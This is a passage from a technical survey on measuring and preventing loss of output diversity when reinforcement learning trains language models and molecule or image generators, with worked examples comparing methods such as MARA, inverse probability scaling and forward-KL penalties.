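Standardised wording does not count as collapse either. Suppose the three methods with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 each appear in ten equally common wordings, so the effective number of distinct texts is 28. If training leaves one wording for each method, that number falls to 2.8, but the effective number of methods remains 2.8.

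Yu and colleagues count an output only if both its reasoning and its final answer are valid. A language model judged validity, so its errors can change the result.

The effective number gives little weight to rare methods, so it can miss a loss of diversity when those are the methods at risk. With three methods at shares of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the effective number is 2.10, and losing the third method lowers it only to 2.00. It also stays the same if two methods swap shares, so outputs can shift from a hard method to an easy one without changing it.

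### Token entropy

Training software usually logs a cheaper quantity, the average uncertainty about the next token:

$$H_{\text{tok}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $T$ is its length. Many papers treat a fall in this number as a sign of collapse, but it mixes correct answers with wrong ones. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in failed attempts than in successful ones for all 12 trained models they compared. When they restricted the comparison to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear in 10 of the 12.

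Suppose correct answers average 0.2 and incorrect ones 0.5. If accuracy rises from 40% to 90%, the overall average falls from 0.38 to 0.23, even if nothing has changed among the correct answers.

A model can also have very low token entropy and still use several methods. If it chooses evenly between two methods at one point in a 500-token solution and is fully predictable everywhere else, its average token entropy is $\log 2/500$, or about 0.0014. This may help explain how a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GTPO, a variant of GRPO, finished with 84% of its effective modes even though its token entropy fell close to zero within the first quarter of training.

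High token entropy is no more reassuring, because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose counting only correct outputs:

$$H_{\text{eff}}=-\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)\log\pi(y).$$

This removes the errors but makes the measure depend on accuracy again. If a model doubles the probability of every correct solution, $H_{\text{eff}}$ almost doubles, even though the mix of solutions is the same. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and measure the variety of strategies separately.

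### Pass@k curves that cross

The crossing curves that Yue and colleagues reported are the best-known warning sign of lost solutions. To plot such curves, researchers usually draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k for every smaller $k$ from the same set:

$$\text{pass@}k\approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 256, the estimate of pass@16 is 12%.

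Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times and tested it on competition mathematics. Average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. With 64 attempts, the trained models still scored higher than the original model (60.8% against 57.8%), but with 256 they scored lower (68.3% against 69.1%). The last gap is about as large as the usual variation between training runs, so on its own it is weak evidence that correct outputs were lost.

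Crossing curves can also mislead when guessing is easy. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers between them. The starting model solved every question when given 8,192 attempts at each. Guessing uniformly among 30 answers gives a 99.98% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts.

Dragoi and colleagues suggest also reporting Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction $\tau$ of its attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first model covers 100% of the problems at a threshold of 0.2 but 0% at 0.8, while the second covers 50% at both. Raising the threshold filters out lucky guesses, but also real solutions that the model rarely finds. Checking the reasoning,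 or using tasks such as formal proof where guesses almost never pass, limits lucky guesses without discarding those rare solutions.

A model can lose solution methods even as its pass@k rises. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* that GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's pass@32 from 60.3% to 64.4%. On another set of problems, each chosen for having at least three workable approaches, the average number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79.

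### Clustering and the choice of threshold

Counting methods requires a rule for when two solutions are the same. A common procedure turns each solution into a list of numbers and measures the cosine distance

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

then merges solutions that are closer than a threshold. Suppose two versions of one method are 0.10 apart, and a third solution, by another method, is 0.20 from both. A threshold of 0.05 gives three modes, 0.15 gives two and 0.25 gives one.

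Sometimes no distance threshold can separate outputs that differ in substance from outputs that differ only in wording. Lee and colleagues found that small rewrites, such as changing $y=mx+b$ to $mx-y+b=0$, often made solutions by the same method score as further apart than solutions by different methods. Correct solutions also share a lot of text, because they restate the same problem and format the answer in the same way. Standard measures usually distinguished a set with one approach from a set with two, but did much worse when both sets already contained several. Stories pose a similar problem, because two stories can have the same plot but different wording.

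Fu and colleagues chose their threshold with unusual care, fixing it before they compared any models. Two mathematicians labelled 600 pairs of solutions as using the same strategy or different ones. On held-out pairs, 88% of the program's matches were correct, and it found 84% of the true matches.

Fu and colleagues also compared exactly eight correct solutions per problem from each model. Otherwise, a more accurate model would look more varied simply because it has more correct solutions to count. A method used in 5% of a model's correct solutions has a 34% chance of appearing among 8 of them and a 71% chance among 24. But the researchers could use only problems that both models had solved at least 8 times in 32 attempts, which excludes the hard problems, where a method is most likely to vanish.

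A language model can do the grouping instead. Lee and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 85% of 80 pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. Such groupings depend somewhat on what else is in the set. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) grouped all the solutions to a problem, then grouped smaller subsets from scratch, and the two groupings agreed on about 88% of pairs. Grouping outputs from before and after training together, without telling the judge which is which, keeps this dependence on the set from being mistaken for an effect of training.

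The judge should also be one that was not used in training. When Lee and colleagues rewarded a model for variety as measured by one judge, the number of approaches fell 18% by that judge's count and 38% by an independent judge's.

### Precision and recall

Images and molecules rarely divide into clearly separate methods. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) proposes evaluating generators with two numbers, because a single distance cannot distinguish bad outputs from missing ones. Precision is the share of generated items that fall within the range of the real data, and recall is the share of real items that fall within the range of the generated data. If 10% of real plates have a painted rim and a generator draws only good plain plates, its precision is 100% and its recall is 90%.

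The usual way to draw these ranges comes from Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. A network turns each image into a point, and each point gets a ball that reaches its third-nearest neighbour in its own set. Recall is then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{real points inside at least one generated ball}}{\text{all real points}}.$$

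Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found cases where the Fréchet Inception Distance, the image counterpart of FCD, failed to detect lost outputs. The generator BigGAN had a good distance for lemons and broccoli, although its recall was very low. Pictures of lemons differ so little that missing most of the variation barely changes the distance.

The reference set for testing reward training should contain only correct outputs from the starting model. If it also contains errors, recall falls when the model stops making them.

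One stray output can inflate recall. Suppose the generated points lie at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, and the ball around each point reaches only to its nearest neighbour. The ball around 10 then has a radius of 8, so recall counts real points at 5 and 8 as covered even though the generator makes nothing like them. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes coverage, which instead uses balls around the real points and counts how many contain a generated point.

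Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar tested six diversity measures on artificial data in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (2025). Nearest-neighbour recall detected modes vanishing one at a time, but not nine of ten modes becoming steadily rarer together, probably because a few remaining examples are enough to cover a region. In a sample of 50,000, a type of image that falls from 10% to 0.1% still has 50 examples. Another measure, coverage, passed both tests but failed others. None of the six measures had stabilised by 1,000 data points.

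*Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) applied these measures to text and found a trade-off between quality and diversity, especially in models tuned on instructions or human feedback.

### The birthday test

In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from. Arora and Zhang used the same arithmetic in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* to estimate how many different images a generator can make. If it draws evenly from $N$ images, a sample of $s$ contains a repeat with probability

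$$1-e^{-s^2/2N}.$$

If a generator can produce 10,000 different images, a sample of 100 has a 39% chance of containing a repeat, and a sample of 118 has an even chance. Repeats in samples of about $\sqrt N$ therefore suggest that the generator can produce about $N$ different images.

Generated images seldom match pixel for pixel, so a program picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each sample and a person decided whether any were duplicates. For faces from DCGAN, a standard GAN, samples of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests roughly 160,000 distinct faces. For another GAN, this took samples of about 1,000, which suggests roughly a million. The closest training photographs were clearly different from the duplicates, so the generators had not simply memorised their data. The estimated number of distinct faces from DCGAN also grew with the size of its judge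 network, as the theory of limited judges predicts.

A single very common output can make the estimate much too low. If one image makes up 10% of the output and the rest is endlessly varied, 20 samples contain a repeat of that image 61% of the time, which suggests a range of only a few hundred. This can happen in practice. The same noise pattern corrupted about 5% of one generator's bedroom images. The test also doesn't identify which outputs are missing. Applied to correct outputs before and after training, it could show that their range had shrunk, but not whether the ones that are hard to produce had been lost.

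### How sample size distorts the results

Many of these measures change with the number of outputs, even for the same generator. Özcelik and Grisoni (*How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery*, 2025) generated about a billion molecules to see how much this matters. They trained three kinds of model on known drug-like molecules, tuned them on 320 active molecules for each of three proteins, and scored samples of 100 to 1,000,000 molecules.

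The Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) between the designs and the tuning molecules fell as the sample grew and levelled off only beyond 10,000 designs, but studies typically use 1,000 or 10,000. For two of the three proteins, the FCD to the tuning set was even lower for the inactive molecules than for the much smaller set of held-out active ones.

Ranking generators by uniqueness, the share of outputs that are not repeats, can give opposite results at different sample sizes. Suppose generator X draws evenly from 1,000 molecules, while generator Y makes the same molecule half the time and a new one otherwise. In a sample of 100, X is about 95% unique and Y 51%. In a sample of 10,000, X is 10% unique and Y 50%.

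Counting clusters of dissimilar molecules ranked the models consistently at every sample size, as did counting distinct substructures, which was up to 85 times faster. Both counts rise with sample size, so Özcelik and Grisoni recommend comparing models on equal numbers of designs, preferably at least 100,000. Sampling settings need to match too. In their tests, restricting a model to its three most likely options for each symbol made the molecules repetitive without any further training.

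### An audit by production cost

None of these measures directly shows whether training removes the outputs that are hardest to produce. An audit can combine several of them to check this, though it is not an established standard.

1. Collect outputs known to be correct, from people, other generators or a large sample from the starting model.
2. Sort them into groups by one form of production cost, such as length.
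3. Draw equal numbers of new outputs from the starting and trained models, with the same settings.
4. Count how often each group appears among the correct outputs.

Detecting a loss requires a second sample from the starting model, because some solutions go missing between samples by chance. Suppose the model can produce 1,000 solutions, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt. About 37% of the solutions found in one run of 1,000 attempts would be missing from the next, even with no training in between.

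A hypothetical audit with 10,000 attempts from each model might give these counts:

| Production cost | Correct outputs before | Correct outputs after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2.0 |
| Medium | 600 | 900 | 1.5 |
| High | 60 | 6 | 0.1 |

Accuracy has risen from 47% to 89%. If training had only removed errors, every group of correct outputs would have become about 1.9 times as common. The medium group now makes up a smaller share of correct outputs but is still easier to find than before, whereas the high-cost group has nearly disappeared.

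Zhou's experiments come closest to such an audit. Zhou sorted 3,000 problems by how often the starting model solved them, using separate samples for sorting and measuring. On the problems that the model solved rarely, between about 0.2% and 10% of the time, pass@256 fell by 39 points after GRPO. The overall benchmark curve stayed nearly level and did not show this loss. The paper's tables give conflicting counts of lost problems, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

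Zhou sorted problems rather than different solutions to the same problem. The uplift-rate test on Lean proofs sorted solutions by probability, but it measured whether training had raised their probability, not how often they appeared afterwards. A full audit would sort solutions to the same problem, measure how often they appear after training, and repeat this for each way an output can be hard to produce.

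Groups of outputs that are hard to produce need the most samples. If a group is expected to appear three times in a sample, it will be absent about 5% of the time by chance. The audit also misses correct outputs that nobody has collected. A group's count can also fall because the proxy gave its outputs lower scores, rather than because they were hard to produce, so the fairest comparison is between easy and hard outputs that earned the same reward.

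## Training methods that aim at all good outputs

Standard reward objectives do not specify how to divide probability among correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes diversity collapse to this omission. Several recent methods address this by training the generator toward a chosen division.

The earlier example with two correct answers shows how they differ. The starting model gives the easy answer E with probability 0.30, the equally good but hard answer H with probability 0.003, and a wrong answer W the rest of the time.

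### MARA: a bonus for good answers that start out rare

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and change the scores. Setting the ratio of E to H at the penalty's optimum to 1 gives the extra score that H needs, $\beta\log(\pi_0(E)/\pi_0(H))$, which is about 0.46 at $\beta=0.1$. MARA (Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation) applies this rule to each batch of sampled outputs:

1. Set a threshold $\tau$, and count every output that scores at least $\tau$ as good.
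2. Among the good outputs in the batch, pick the one most likely under the starting model. This is the anchor, $z$.
3. Replace the score of each good output $y$ with $R(z)+\beta\log(\pi_0(z)/\pi_0(y))$.
4. Leave the other scores alone and update the generator as usual.

In a batch that contains both answers, E is the anchor and keeps its score of 1, while H gets 1.46. These scores cancel the good outputs' starting probabilities out of the Gibbs target, so E and H each get very nearly half the probability. The method also removes differences in proxy reward above the threshold, so if the proxy gave H only 0.9 and $\tau$ were 0.8, H would still get 1.46.

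The bonus changes where training ends up much more than it changes the early speed. Under the simple gradient equation, E's logit at first rises about 60 times as fast as H's with the bonus, compared with 100 times without it.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a small task: Qwen2.5-3B had to produce 1 or 2 at random, with full reward for either. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs approached an even split without losing accuracy.

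The results on realistic tasks are more modest. On creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B trained with MARA scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. The count of functionally distinct answers was 4.14 for MARA and 3.96 for GRPO, a difference smaller than the standard errors of about 0.25. A version of MARA with a forward KL penalty did better on both measures, at 1.60 and 4.62. Neither version produced more diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, than GRPO, and both produced less than the starting model.

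GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a method for training molecule generators, and rewarded predicted binding together with ease of synthesis. On one task, the number of unique molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834, but #Circles, which counts structurally distinct successes, fell from 67 to 59. Both differences were statistically significant. MARA aims to make individual molecules equally probable, so a large family of near-copies can receive most of the total probability.

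### Dividing each reward by its frequency

Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, removes the advantage that common outcomes have in the updates. It divides each outcome's score $r_i$ by its current probability $p_i$. The average scaled score is then $\sum_k p_k(r_k/p_k)=\sum_k r_k$, and the gradient equation becomes

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=p_i\left(\frac{r_i}{p_i}-\sum_k r_k\right)=r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k .$$

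The updates stop when

$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k},$$

so each outcome's final probability is proportional to its reward. E and H each end with 50%. If H scored 0.9, it would still get 47%, whereas under a KL penalty of 0.1 it would be 272 times rarer than E. H also gains faster, with its logit rising 2.5 times as fast as E's at the start.

IPS-GRPO, the practical version, estimates $p_i$ as the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. Suppose eight attempts include three of E, one of H and four wrong answers. Ordinary GRPO gives every correct attempt a weight of +1. Dividing each correct attempt's reward by its outcome's frequency gives each E a reward of 2.67 and H a reward of 8, which changes the weights to +0.26 for each E and +2.32 for H.

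That group is rare, as only 2.4% of groups of eight contain H. In the others, the scaling multiplies all of E's scores by the same number, and GRPO's standardisation cancels it. Averaged over many groups, E therefore initially receives about 40 times as much scaled reward as H, although in theory the amounts should be equal. With 64 attempts per group, E would receive about six times as much.

In the grid with two equally rewarded destinations, IPS-GRPO kept visiting both, whereas GRPO ended up visiting only one. However, IPS-GRPO used only a few of the available paths. In another grid, with four equally good regions in two dimensions, IPS-GRPO covered all four and reduced the distance to the reward-proportional distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In a four-dimensional version with 16 regions, the distance fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

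The strongest results come from HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have a known, finite list of valid answers. A language model might have to propose every causal graph that fits some experimental data, or every stack of blocks that matches a view from above. The table gives the share of valid answers that each trained model recovered. FlowRL is another training method that aims to preserve variety.

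| Training | Causal graphs | Block structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the figure for causal graphs comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and a floor on the estimated frequency, which prevents rare outcomes from getting very large weights. Training with groups of four recovered only 17.6%, barely more than GRPO, and the results for groups of 32 and 64 ranged from 26% to 42%. Larger groups give better frequency estimates but allow more extreme weights.

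IPS-GRPO also beat REINVENT on the two chemistry tasks that GX-Chen and colleagues used. On the first, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 unique molecules scoring above 0.80, while REINVENT found 5,695. These results don't show whether IPS-GRPO is better than MARA, because the baseline results differ so much between the two studies. On the second task, REINVENT found 100 successes within about 1,430 scored molecules in the MARA experiments, but only one in 5,000 in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues.

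### Flow networks and their descendants

The goal of sampling in proportion to reward comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, and probability flows through those steps like water through pipes. Training adjusts the flows so that the flow into each partly built object equals the flow out, and the flow into each finished object equals its reward. If the generator chooses each step in proportion to its flow, finished objects appear in proportion to their rewards. In the grid where 35 paths lead to one destination and seven to the other, the two destinations would receive the same total flow if their rewards were equal.

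RGFN, the molecule generator that found about 34,700 distinct products where GRPO found one, is a GFlowNet. GFlowNets need their own training objective, so they are harder to add to the software that developers already use for language models.

*FlowRL* (2025) adapts the idea to reasoning in language models. It reports average improvements on mathematics benchmarks of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, an older reward-training method. Later comparisons were less favourable. FlowRL collapsed onto one region in the two-dimensional grid, as GRPO did, and recovered fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of the three HypoSpace tasks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks of 40.2% for FlowRL and 42.5% for GRPO. Developers of competing methods ran all these later tests and had less reason to tune FlowRL carefully, but its advantage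 does not carry over to every setting.

Counting frequencies also fails when outputs never repeat exactly, as with images. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, replace the count with a measure of crowding. A network turns each output in the group into a point $y_i$, and the method computes

$$\rho_i=\sum_{j=1}^{G}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),\qquad \tilde r_i=\frac{r_i}{\rho_i}.$$

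Here $G$ is the group size and $h$ sets how close two outputs must be to count as neighbours. If seven of eight images are nearly identical and the eighth is far away, each of the seven keeps about a seventh of its reward, and the eighth keeps all of it.

One test of density scaling used a policy that moves across a square and earns a reward based on where it stops. The reward has four equally high peaks. A policy trained with GRPO always stopped at the same peak. With density scaling, each peak received between 23.6% and 25.8% of the stops, closer to equal shares than the 18.7–31.8% from a GFlowNet. The GFlowNet reproduced the fine shape of the reward around each peak slightly better.

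In a more practical test, a language model rewrote prompts for a fixed image generator. Given "A snowman standing in the yard", the GRPO-trained model wrote nearly identical prompts, and the resulting images were similar night scenes. Density scaling produced more varied settings. With a reward for beauty and prompt fidelity, density scaling raised the estimated number of distinct images per prompt from 8.8 to 13.0 on one set of captions and left the quality scores almost unchanged. But CADS, which adds variety during sampling without reward training, reached 12.9 and matched the prompts better.

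The gain was larger, from 9.5 to 20.1, when the reward was 1 for any image whose prompt-matching score exceeded 0.20. The average matching score then fell from 0.26 to 0.22. Because every image above the threshold gets the same reward, the model can gain variety by producing images that score closer to it.

### Changing the KL penalty

Another proposal is to use the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, as the penalty instead of the reverse. It becomes infinite if the generator gives zero probability to an output that the starting model could produce, so it seems to guarantee coverage.

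GX-Chen and colleagues show why this guarantee is weak. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, which means that $R(y)+\beta\pi_0(y)/\pi(y)$ has the same value, $\Lambda$, for every output. Hence

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)} .$$

If E and H score the same, their ratio remains 100:1, as it does under the usual penalty. The forward penalty for making an output rarer is proportional to that output's starting probability, so it does little to protect H. If H became ten times rarer than at the start, the penalty on it would be only $0.1\times0.003\times\ln 10$, or about 0.0007, at $\beta=0.1$.

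The next table compares each method's optimum, using $\beta=0.1$ wherever there is a penalty. The last column shows the case where E and H both score 1.

| Method | E:H if H scores 1 | E:H if H scores 0.9 | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (reverse) KL penalty | 100:1 | 272:1 | 0.01% |
| Forward KL penalty | 100:1 | 410:1 | 7% |
| MARA, threshold 0.8 | 1:1 | 1:1 | 0.005% |
| Inverse probability scaling, no penalty | 1:1 | 1.1:1 | 0 |

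The forward penalty has an advantage when it is weak. At $\beta=0.01$ and with H scoring 0.9, the ratio is about 3,400:1, compared with 2.2 million:1 for the reverse penalty. Neither preserves H well, but the forward penalty's ratio grows roughly in proportion to $1/\beta$ instead of exponentially.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also finds that an ideal update under either direction leaves the mix of equally rewarded answers unchanged. Real updates rely on random samples, though, and the paper proves that under certain conditions the resulting noise steadily lowers a generator's expected entropy, even when every output earns the same reward. Its proposed penalty, Conditional KL, applies only to the mix of correct answers. In the example, it would resist any change in the 100:1 ratio but would not stop training from removing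 W.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses forward KL in a way that avoids some of these problems. Before training, the starting model attempts each problem eight times. The problems it nearly always solves form a rehearsal set, on which the generator learns, without reward, to keep giving the starting model's correct answers. On all other problems, the generator trains for reward without a penalty. Another version replaces forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the symmetric measure behind the original GAN objective.

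Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write SQL database queries. Bird resembles the training data, Spider is a different set of queries, and the last column averages pass@k over six mathematics tests unrelated to the training. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
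| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon rehearsal | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, the forward and reverse penalties preserved pass@16 equally well. Rehearsal helped mainly on tasks unlike the training data, so its clearest benefit is that the model forgets less. The direction of the penalty does seem to matter on those tasks. Li, Zhou and colleagues tried divergences between the two directions, and pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 83.6% as they moved towards forward KL.

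Rehearsing every problem the starting model could solve raised pass@16 on Bird to 76.6%, above the starting model's level, but reduced single-attempt accuracy to 57.4%. The paper's recommended version rehearses only problems solved in all eight attempts. The example problem, with a 30% success rate, would not qualify, so nothing would directly protect H.

DMPO, the method from *Beyond Mode Collapse*, tries to match a target distribution within each group of attempts. The target gives attempt $i$ a share proportional to $\exp(r_i/\alpha)$, and a squared-error term moves the generator's shares towards the target. DMPO computes the generator's shares from the average log-probability per token to avoid favouring short answers.

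That choice undermines the theory. If E and H each have 100 tokens, a hundredfold difference in their probabilities becomes a difference of less than 5% per token, so the imbalance hardly affects the new term. A perfect match would make only the per-token averages proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, although the paper concludes that whole answers would appear in that proportion. With $\alpha=1$ and 100-token answers, a score difference of 0.1 would make the higher-scoring answer $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other.

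DMPO still performed well. On ten kinds of optimisation puzzle, such as finding a short route through several cities, its solutions averaged 43.9% of the quality of a conventional solver's, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On versions with pictures, DMPO scored 43.1%, FlowRL 38.9% and GRPO 38.4%. The matching term on its own scored 38.5%, only 0.1 points above GRPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO's average accuracy was 44.5%, two points above GRPO's. None of these tests measures how many different good solutions the model can still produce.

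### Shared limits

All the methods that rescale rewards work only if H appears among the samples. Suppose a run makes eight attempts at the example problem on each of 20 passes through the data. If H kept its starting probability, it would have a 38% chance of appearing at least once, while an answer that started at one in a million would have about a 0.02% chance. The unlikeliness reward for Lean proofs and the preference pairs in DivPO have the same limit, since they also choose among sampled outputs. If H never appears, someone has to supply it, for example by writing it.

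The effect of these methods also depends on which outputs count as different. If inverse probability scaling treats each final answer to a mathematics problem as an outcome, all correct solutions count as the same outcome, and the scaling does nothing to preserve variety among them. If it treats each full text as an outcome, almost every attempt is unique, so the frequencies are all equal and the scaling cancels out. MARA's target gives equal probability to individual texts, so a solution method with 1,000 possible wordings would get 100 times as much probability as one with ten.

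In density scaling, the choice of embedding and the width $h$ determine which outputs are treated as similar. If the width is too small, no two images count as neighbours, and if it is too large, they all do. In one test, the estimated number of distinct images was 10.0 at a width of 10, 19.8 at 25 and 12.1 at 30. Mesh Learning instead depends for its variety on the strategies that another language model suggests.

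Sampling in proportion to reward also produces many mediocre outputs. If one molecule scores 1.0 and a hundred others score 0.1, the best one gets only 9% of the samples. In the four-peak task, the average reward was 6.96 for GRPO, 4.59 for density scaling and 3.44 for the GFlowNet. The GFlowNet's low average is expected, because exact proportional sampling from round, bell-shaped peaks like these gives an average reward of half their height, or about 3.5. Raising the scores to a power before sampling would reduce the problem. With the fourth power, the best of the 101 molecules would get 99% of the samples. But higher powers also magnify small scoring errors, which brings back the original cause of collapse.

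Proportional sampling is sensitive to scoring errors that do not affect ordinary training. For example, adding 0.1 to every score leaves an ordinary update unchanged, but under inverse probability scaling it would give each wrong answer a score of 0.1 and therefore a permanent share of the output. With 1,000 different wrong answers, those shares would add up to 98%.

A threshold removes low-scoring outputs but not errors that score well. Sinha and colleagues warn that more variety can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward does not penalise them enough. Suppose the example had ten different worthless answers that the proxy wrongly scored 1, each with a starting probability of one in a million. Under an ordinary KL penalty of 0.1, they would together make up about 0.003% of the output at the optimum. MARA would raise each one's score to about 2.26, and together they would make up 83% of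 its target distribution. A run might never sample answers that rare, in which case the generator would not learn to produce them, for the same reason that these methods cannot recover a good answer it has lost.
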